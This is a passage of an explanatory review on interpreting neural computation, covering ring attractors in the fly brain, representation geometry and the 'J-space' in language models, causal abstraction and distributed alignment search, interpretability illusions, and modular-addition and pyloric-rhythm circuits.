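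Even a genuine rotation in motor cortex activity wouldn't show that motor cortex produces it alone. Hari Kalidindi and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated arm and found rotations even in networks without recurrent connections, because feedback from the arm already contained them. Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) silenced the thalamus, which sends input to the cortex, in mice reaching for food. This disrupted both cortical activity and the movement, which suggests that the pattern depends on several interacting regions.

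### The fly's compass

The fly's sense of direction is a stronger case, because theory, recordings, interventions and wiring all support the same mechanism. In the mid-1990s, theorists including William Skaggs and Kechen Zhang proposed a ring of neurons, each representing one direction, to explain cells in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction. Neighbours excite one another while inhibition suppresses the rest, so a single bump of activity remains, and it can settle anywhere on the ring. The ring is an attractor like the line above, but with its ends joined.

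The bump also has to move when the animal turns. Suppose there are eight positions, and the neurons at each one excite two other cells, one that sends its signal a step clockwise and one that sends it a step anticlockwise. When the animal isn't turning, the two signals balance. During a turn, either the clockwise or the anticlockwise cells become more active and move the bump in the direction they send their signals.

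Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) found such a bump in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain. They imaged the neurons there while a tethered fly walked on a ball inside a virtual arena. The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it kept tracking the turns in darkness, though errors accumulated.

These recordings could still have reflected a heading computed elsewhere, so Sung Soo Kim and colleagues disturbed the ring directly in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), using light to activate neurons at a new position. A bump formed there, the old one disappeared, and the circuit maintained the new bump after the stimulation ended. An attractor should behave this way, whereas if the ring merely copied a heading from elsewhere, the bump should have returned to its old position.

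Other teams found cells that become more active on one side of the brain when the fly turns, and showed that these cells can move the bump. Electron microscopy then showed that the connections from these cells are displaced in opposite directions on the two sides, as the theory requires. Other neurons provide broad inhibition. The connection strengths are unknown, and they matter because a small ring with badly tuned strengths would trap the bump at a few preferred headings. Marcella Noorman and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small ring can hold any heading if its connections are tuned precisely enough.

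### Curves inside a language model

A transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Its residual stream changes from layer to layer, so the path runs through the network's depth, and researchers can look for shapes at each layer. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters since the last break. The activations for successive counts lay close to a curve that wound through a few dimensions. Some attention heads rotated this curve relative to a similar one for the line's width, so that the two lined up when the line was nearly full.

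In a simplified picture, character counts lie on a circle and each character adds 2 degrees, so a width of 40 is at 80 degrees. If a head rotates the count by 10 degrees before comparing it with the width, the two match at a count of 35, five characters before the end.

Other work describes the rule that takes the state from input to output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrote the calculation for a given input as a linear system that reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly. Such a method can freeze the nonlinear parts, much as attribution graphs freeze attention. For example, a neuron might multiply *x* by a gate that depends on *x*. If the gate is 0.88 when *x* is 2, multiplying by 0.88 gives the right answer for that input, but the gate will be different when *x* is 1. A linear system of this kind therefore describes one prediction accurately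 but does not explain why the model used that system.

### Activations that stand for words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average over many inputs instead, to find states that make a model more likely to produce a word at some point, even if not immediately. The idea comes from global workspace theory, in which the brain consists of many specialised processors and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all access. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

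Let **h**ₗ,ₜ be the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*. A Jacobian is a table of partial derivatives, which here record how a small change in this state would affect the final layer at the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂**h**_final,ₜ′ / ∂**h**ₗ,ₜ, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying Jₗ by the matrix that converts the final state into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A direction might raise the score of "spider" in one context and lower it in another. Averaging across contexts cancels such effects, leaving directions that promote the word in general.

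These directions can span the whole activation space, so they don't pick out a plane as PCA does. The researchers define the "J-space" as the states that can be written as a positive sum of a few of them, typically up to 25. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, these sums accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

To test whether this small part matters, they swapped how strongly an activation represents two words. Given the words' directions, **v**₁ and **v**₂, the method estimates how much of each the activation contains, then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7).

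Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". The prompt names neither spiders nor ants, but when the researchers replaced the "spider" direction in the model's activity with the "ant" direction, it answered "6". Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer, and that the swaps didn't work only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8".

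The researchers also represented each intermediate concept without the Jacobian, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part between concepts.

| What was swapped, over 90 prompts | Share of the representation's variance | Predicted answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | About 10–15% | 61% |
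| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

This is the paper's best evidence that the J-space is special, because most of the representation had little effect unless it could change the J-space further on. It also confirms the warning about PCA, since a plot of the highest-variance directions could easily have left out the part that determined the answer.

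### What the model does without the workspace

When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, character counts were almost absent from the J-space while the model was breaking lines, but appeared there when the researchers asked for the count. Changing them there changed the model's answer but not where it broke the line. The count on the curve can therefore guide behaviour without entering the J-space.

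In a broader test, researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Anthropic's summary describes the model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", which is too broad. The model still did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

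In another experiment, the researchers looked for something like an attractor by replacing a country's name with a mixture of the numerical codes for two countries and varying the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other when the mixture crossed a threshold. This resembles a state settling into one of two attractors, although the change takes place over successive layers and the model has no loop to hold the state there.

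### Is it a workspace?

In the brain, recurrent activity sustains the contents of the workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, discuss the lack of this loop in language models as one of the main differences from the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They accept that successive layers can imitate some of this activity, and that a model can reread its own output, but they don't think the original paper fully demonstrates the sudden, competitive entry into the workspace that their theory predicts. They still call the finding a landmark.

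In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues distinguish a set of widely usable representations from a unified workspace. They think the paper gives strong evidence that the set exists, but not yet conclusive evidence that its members share a mechanism. The J-space directions have unusually strong effects on later layers, and some attention heads preferentially copy them. But the method selects directions for their influence on future words, so one would expect large effects even if each direction worked separately. The researchers also don't know how information enters the J-space.

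The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects more fundamentally, calling the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". This objection is serious if the J-space is used to measure experience. It has less force against the claim about function, because the swaps could have disproved that claim by changing what the model reported without changing its reasoning.

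Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested that narrower claim with two colleagues on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports that swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of, and that the multilingual tests worked. The tests of planning in poetry and of arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental error or because the model is less capable. For factual questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. A swap of "France" may therefore have worked in that model only because its direction is related to the one for "Paris". Nanda was still persuaded that models store intermediate results in a space that the method partly reveals, but gave no strong opinion on whether that space is a global workspace. Informal attempts on smaller models have had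 mixed results, including a failure on GPT-2.

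## Testing whether a network runs a proposed algorithm

The spider experiment tested the guess that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls its number of legs. Causal abstraction makes such guesses more exact. The researcher writes the guess as a small algorithm, matches each variable to a part of the network, and makes the same change to a variable and its matching part. If the guess is right, the outputs of the algorithm and the network should still match.

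Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the proposed algorithm is

*S* = *x* + *y*, *w* = *z*, output = *S* + *w*.

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). *S* is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store the value of *S*, which is 9.
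3. Run it on the base input again with *S* set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same change to the network, by copying the activation of the part thought to hold *S* from the source run into the base run.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

The fourth step is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. The algorithm predicts the exact output, 12, which is not the right answer for either input.

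This swap is weak evidence, however, because each source number is 3 more than the matching base number, so copying the sum of any two source numbers raises the output by 6. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses (1, 3, 5) as the base instead, and the three possible sums then give different answers.

| What the part holds | Value from source (4, 5, 6) | Output for base (1, 2, 3) | Output for base (1, 3, 5) |
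|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| *x* + *z* | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so researchers usually test a sample. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) used IIA to compare the three partial sums at each layer of a GPT-2 small trained to add. This was an example of algorithms that fit a network only partly.

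IIA depends on how later parts of the network respond, whereas a probe's score does not. It is also stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a network can solve a task perfectly without following the proposed steps.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways, and the proposed algorithm compared matching phrases before combining the results. A version of BERT answered 88 per cent of the hardest test correctly and partly followed this algorithm, while an older kind of recurrent network answered 46 per cent correctly and showed no sign of following it.

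### Learning which direction to swap

The method above assumes that each variable has its own set of neurons. Suppose instead that the adder's two inner neurons hold *S* + *w* and *S* − *w*, and that the output is the first neuron's activation. The base (1, 3, 5) gives (9, −1) and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (15, 3). The algorithm predicts an output of 14 after the swap, but swapping the first neuron produces 15, and swapping the second leaves the output at 9.

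Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction to swap. If **v** has length 1, the patched activation is

**h**′ = **h**_base + (**v**·**h**_source − **v**·**h**_base) **v**.

With **v** = (1, 1)/√2, the activation becomes (14, 4) and the output is 14. For a variable that needs several directions, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the step as rotating both activations, swapping some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The researcher has to choose the number of directions in advance, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number.

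*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two inputs were equal and the other whether one word entailed another. But the entailment variable could be split into parts that identified the individual words, so the network may not have stored the relation itself.

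An adder can produce the same result. Suppose three inner neurons copy *x*, *y* and *z*, and the output neuron adds all three at once. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns the base activation (1, 3, 5) into (3.5, 5.5, 5), which again adds up to 14. This works for every pair of inputs, so DAS would report a perfect score for *x* + *y*, although no part of the network computes that sum. The addition happens in the swap itself, because moving along this direction sets the sum of the first two neurons. DAS would also report a perfect score for *y* + *z*.

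### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged. For the adder and the base (1, 2, 3), the procedure works backwards from the output:

1. To get an activation for *S*, choose another input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 7).
2. To get one for *w*, choose an input whose third number is also 3, such as (8, 8, 3).
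3. The proposed algorithm implies that *z* doesn't affect *S*, so while computing the activation for *S*, also replace the 7 with the third number from a random input.
4. Compute the output from these activations. It should still be 6.

In a deeper network, the procedure repeats the replacements at every earlier step. Parts that don't appear in the proposed algorithm get their activations from random inputs. The researcher then measures how much worse the network performs over many inputs. If performance falls, the hypothesis omits something that matters or groups together inputs that the network treats differently.

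A wrong hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because the test only checks which inputs a part treats as equivalent. A vague hypothesis, such as "the whole network computes the sum," also passes easily because it permits hardly any replacements. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis like this and making it more specific while checking that performance holds up.

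### Directions that work through a dormant path

When an algorithm chooses the direction to swap, the swap may succeed through a mechanism the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input. Its three inner neurons hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it weren't always zero. The table shows the result of swapping when the base is 1 and the source is 5.

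| Direction patched | Inner activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the same output as patching the third neuron, which normally carries the signal. The first neuron differs between the two inputs, and patching along the combined direction turns that difference into a change in the second neuron, which is normally dormant.

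Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads signal which position the name movers should avoid. They used DAS to look for a direction carrying this position in a layer of ordinary neurons between the two groups of heads, and another in the residual stream. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one.

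| What was patched | Reduction in the lead (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect. A learned direction can easily include some of these dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed that part of the direction, most of the effect disappeared, so they concluded that the patch had created a path the model doesn't normally use. Further experiments supported the claim that the residual-stream direction does carry the position.

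Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject the third neuron in the copying network. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output only to 1.8. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and this calculation doesn't rescale it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it brings the output back to 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two here. Only one direction in this network affects the output, and both reduce to it. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this small example, since rotating the inner layer makes the two directions swap roles.

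For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, in contrast to an IIA of around 85 per cent in the language model Alpaca. They also warn that halving the lead can mean very little. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. That is a fair warning about the measure, but the model's average lead on this task is large. Removing 46.7 per cent of it would take the right name from more than 30 times as probable as the wrong one to only about 6 or 7 times, which is a substantial effect for a layer that normally contributes almost nothing.

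Both groups agree that this layer carries little of the position signal, but they disagree about what to call a direction that can still control that signal. Wu and colleagues correctly regard the direction as a fact about the network's geometry, though presenting it as the way GPT-2 finds the name would be a mistake.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. In GPT-2, even the residual-stream direction validated by Makelov and colleagues had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Training a direction to produce an effect may therefore exaggerate how much the network relies on it. But a larger effect doesn't by itself show that the direction is an illusion, because patching the whole state might also copy signals that oppose the direction.

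### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows curved, nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
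2. Every input produces a different activation at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Because every activation identifies its input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the map can return any activation that makes the network give the predicted output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting.

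The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring numerical rounding, the second condition almost always holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

They also tested whether such maps can be learned. In one task, a network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two lists and the last two were either both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. It did this with almost perfect accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for an algorithm that checks both pairs was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had finished using the two comparisons by then. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons took place. IIA still exceeded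 80 per cent in a network with random weights.

The experiments on indirect object identification used Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and then chooses the other. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet a nonlinear map gave perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. Because the untrained models could not solve the task, the map must have supplied much of the solution. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network can solve the task.

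In the first task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first list and compares everything at the end. IIA stayed around 50 per cent for every type of map, no better than guessing. The layers seemed to contain the necessary information, so the researchers suspect that the map was too small to use it.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. By deleting different sets of neurons and connections, they found 85 reduced networks, or circuits, that still gave every right answer. They then looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its inputs. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit,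 or 45,543 in total.

They also started from algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched. Exclusive-or can be built from simpler gates in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is on but not both. They tried two such algorithms and found 159 matches with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore can't decide which method this single network uses, whereas the counting and difference methods in the first section belonged to two separate networks.

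Many of the 45,543 explanations presumably overlap, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one neuron. But no network had exactly one circuit explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though using more than four gates made no clear further difference. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, which learn many tasks but also have far more parts. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

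Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously, and see the dispute over illusions as partly a disagreement about goals. Doing without a unique explanation is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which steps the network takes, because two explanations can make the same predictions for every test so far and different ones for the next.

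### Ways to narrow the choice

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that later parts of a network can easily use information they can read linearly. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear codes, which a linear search would miss.

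Linear maps can also find false matches, as with the adder that only copies its inputs. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports maps that imitate a proposed variable by linking unrelated features, including one in which a subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but more flexible linear maps made false matches more likely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes of representation preserve a given abstraction, but doesn't help to choose the abstraction.

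To rule out bad maps, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable its own separate parts, penalising maps that ignore real influences, and changing several variables at once. It reports that these measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. They wouldn't reject the copying adder, because its *x* + *y* and *z* lie along separate directions and respond correctly when swapped together.

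Testing a map on new inputs is essential because DAS learns its parameters and can overfit. Wu and colleagues criticise one of Makelov's experiments, on factual recall, for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction might only make the model return the source's answer. The new inputs also have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences that reused the names from training, but IIA was low when the test sentences contained different names. This is the best evidence that those maps had memorised the task. It is also useful to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, because a map that does equally well there is little evidence of what training produced.

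Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. The simplicity of the map is more informative. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map worked from the start of training, but maps of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The score for linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance improved. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they have no formal argument for how much accuracy should justify a more complicated map.

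A researcher can avoid choosing a map by predicting the network's mistakes. Suppose the adder computes *x* + *y* first, in a part that can't represent a number above 15. It should then get (9, 8, 0) wrong and (0, 8, 9) right, while a network with the same limit that adds *y* and *z* first should do the reverse. The researcher can tell the two apart from their ordinary outputs alone. The bracket-counting circuit passed this kind of test when the model failed on long lists, as predicted. Causal scrubbing can also test hypotheses that predict mistakes, because the proposed algorithm may be an imperfect rule that gives wrong answers where the network does. Testing by mistakes requires a network that makes them and rival algorithms that would make different ones.

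## From one mechanism to a general principle

A correct account of how one network adds three digits describes only that network. To extend the account to other networks, a researcher has to say which systems it covers, say which details may differ between them, and predict something about a system that nobody has examined. The ring of neurons that theorists proposed for rats met this standard when it fit the fly's compass. In artificial networks, researchers have looked for general principles in modular addition, the clock arithmetic from the first section.

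### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right. It works like this:

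1. The embedding turns each number into a point on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to find the point for the sum, using cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output weights compare that point with the point for each possible answer *c* and add up the results over several frequencies:

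score of *c* = Σₖ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a multiple of 113. When all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

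This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with it slightly improved the predictions. Performance clearly worsened when any of the five frequencies was removed, but not when the others were. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with other depths and prime moduli. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same kind of trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

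### The same circles, used differently

These results suggest the general principle that networks add by rotating. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using addition modulo 59. The rotation method, which they call the Clock, requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, and attention makes this possible. They therefore also trained transformers with constant attention, in which every position always received the same weight. These networks still placed numbers on circles, but they worked from the midpoint of the two inputs' points, a method the researchers call the Pizza.

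An ordinary clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, and 12 counts as 0.

| Inputs | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 0.87 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 60° | 0.50 | 4 |
| 6 and 10 | 240° | 0.50 | 4 |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 6 | None | 0 | 6 |

The midpoints for every pair that adds up to 4 lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, or that plus 180°. The network can use absolute values to approximately double it. If the midpoint is at (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ), then |*r* cos θ| − |*r* sin θ| is within 0.17*r* of *r* cos 2θ. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

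The two methods give different scores on each circle:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a network using the Pizza should give different answers more similar scores when its inputs are nearly opposite each other. The network with constant attention showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network answered 33 per cent of pairs correctly with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because inputs that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

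The researchers then mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some seemed to use both methods at once. However, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers closely enough in circles to be included in the comparison. The criterion was strict, but Zhong and colleagues left the other networks largely unexplained.

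### One description of both methods

An earlier attempt at a broader principle had failed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied addition and other operations, including combining permutations (reorderings of a list). It proposed that networks represent each element as an operation like a rotation and combine these operations. Other researchers then trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

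McCracken and colleagues look for a more abstract description, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only one number belongs to both sets. The method doesn't work exactly for 59 because 59 is prime, but a network can use overlapping sets of neighbours instead.

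At frequency 17, adding 7 moves a number one place round the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. Suppose some neurons respond only when the answer is within two places of 10, which means 55, 3, 10, 17 or 24. At frequency 3, adding 20 moves a number one place, so other neurons might respond to 29, 49, 10, 30 or 50. The two sets share only the number 10. Real neurons respond to wider sets, so the network needs more frequencies and adds up the neurons' outputs. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general method.

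The description also makes a quantitative prediction. If a network with modulus *n* gives equal weight to *m* randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, whenever

*m* > 2[ln *n* − ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For *n* = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance of a lead above 0.6. With a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies are enough for a lead above 0.8. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. The prediction does not cover networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn about *n*/2 frequencies. Because it could have failed for the other networks, its success supports the principle better than the shared plan alone does.

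Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and deny that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They group all the neurons that use one frequency, study the shape of the group's activity, and report equivalent shapes across hundreds of circuits. Their conclusion depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm. Two networks can arrange their activity in the same shape even if only one of them gives weak scores to nearly opposite inputs. Someone looking for inputs that might cause errors would need to know about that difference.

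### Many settings for one rhythm

Biologists know this problem from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In its pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated the circuit with seven synapses and one model neuron for each group. Two of the neurons had five versions each and the third had six, which makes 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could each have five different strengths and the other three could each have six, giving 150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits.

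Of these, 4,047,375 (20 per cent) produced bursts in the right order. They then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 were in the natural range for 452,516 circuits (2.2 per cent). These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was above 3 nanosiemens, a unit of conductance, in only 0.1 per cent of the matching circuits. It is also weak in real animals.

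Each strength can vary widely, but not every combination works. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 1. One animal might have strengths of 2 and ½, and another ½ and 2. Averaging the two animals gives 1¼ for both strengths, and their product is about 1.56, so a circuit with these values would produce no rhythm. A researcher who averaged measurements from many animals could describe a circuit that doesn't work. The general principle in this example is that the product of the two strengths must be 1.

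Bittner, Palmigiano and colleagues (2021), in *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference*, developed a way to find such relations. They train a neural network to generate model settings that are as varied as possible while still producing a chosen behaviour. They then identify sensitive directions, in which small changes to the settings disrupt the behaviour, and robust ones, in which they don't. In the example, raising both strengths together is a sensitive direction, while raising one and lowering the other is a robust one. One of their test cases was a model of the stomach circuit, where the chosen behaviour was a neuron firing about 0.55 times a second. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) compares these two kinds of parameter in a model of the pyloric circuit and reports the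 result given in its title.

The 2.2 per cent figure doesn't measure how much real lobsters vary, because it depends on which strengths the researchers chose to simulate. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of models is suitable for determining this. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that circuits that produce the same rhythm may respond differently when disturbed. Prinz and colleagues expected fewer settings to qualify if the models also had to work in the presence of the chemicals that modify the rhythm in animals.

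### Harder tasks and larger networks

If harder tasks rule out some of a circuit's possible settings, networks trained on them should be more alike. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on 3,400 networks and four tasks, including the pulse-memory task that Sussillo and Barak had analysed. They made the tasks harder by adding channels and, for one task, also by lengthening the delay. They then compared networks that had started from different random weights.

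| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that changes internal features more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network, with the amount of feature change held fixed | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simple weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

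When the task is hard, a rule for how activity changes is therefore more likely to carry over to another network, while a list of weights is less likely to. The result for size is conditional, because making an ordinary recurrent network larger also tends to make training change its features less, which can make its activity less like that of other networks.

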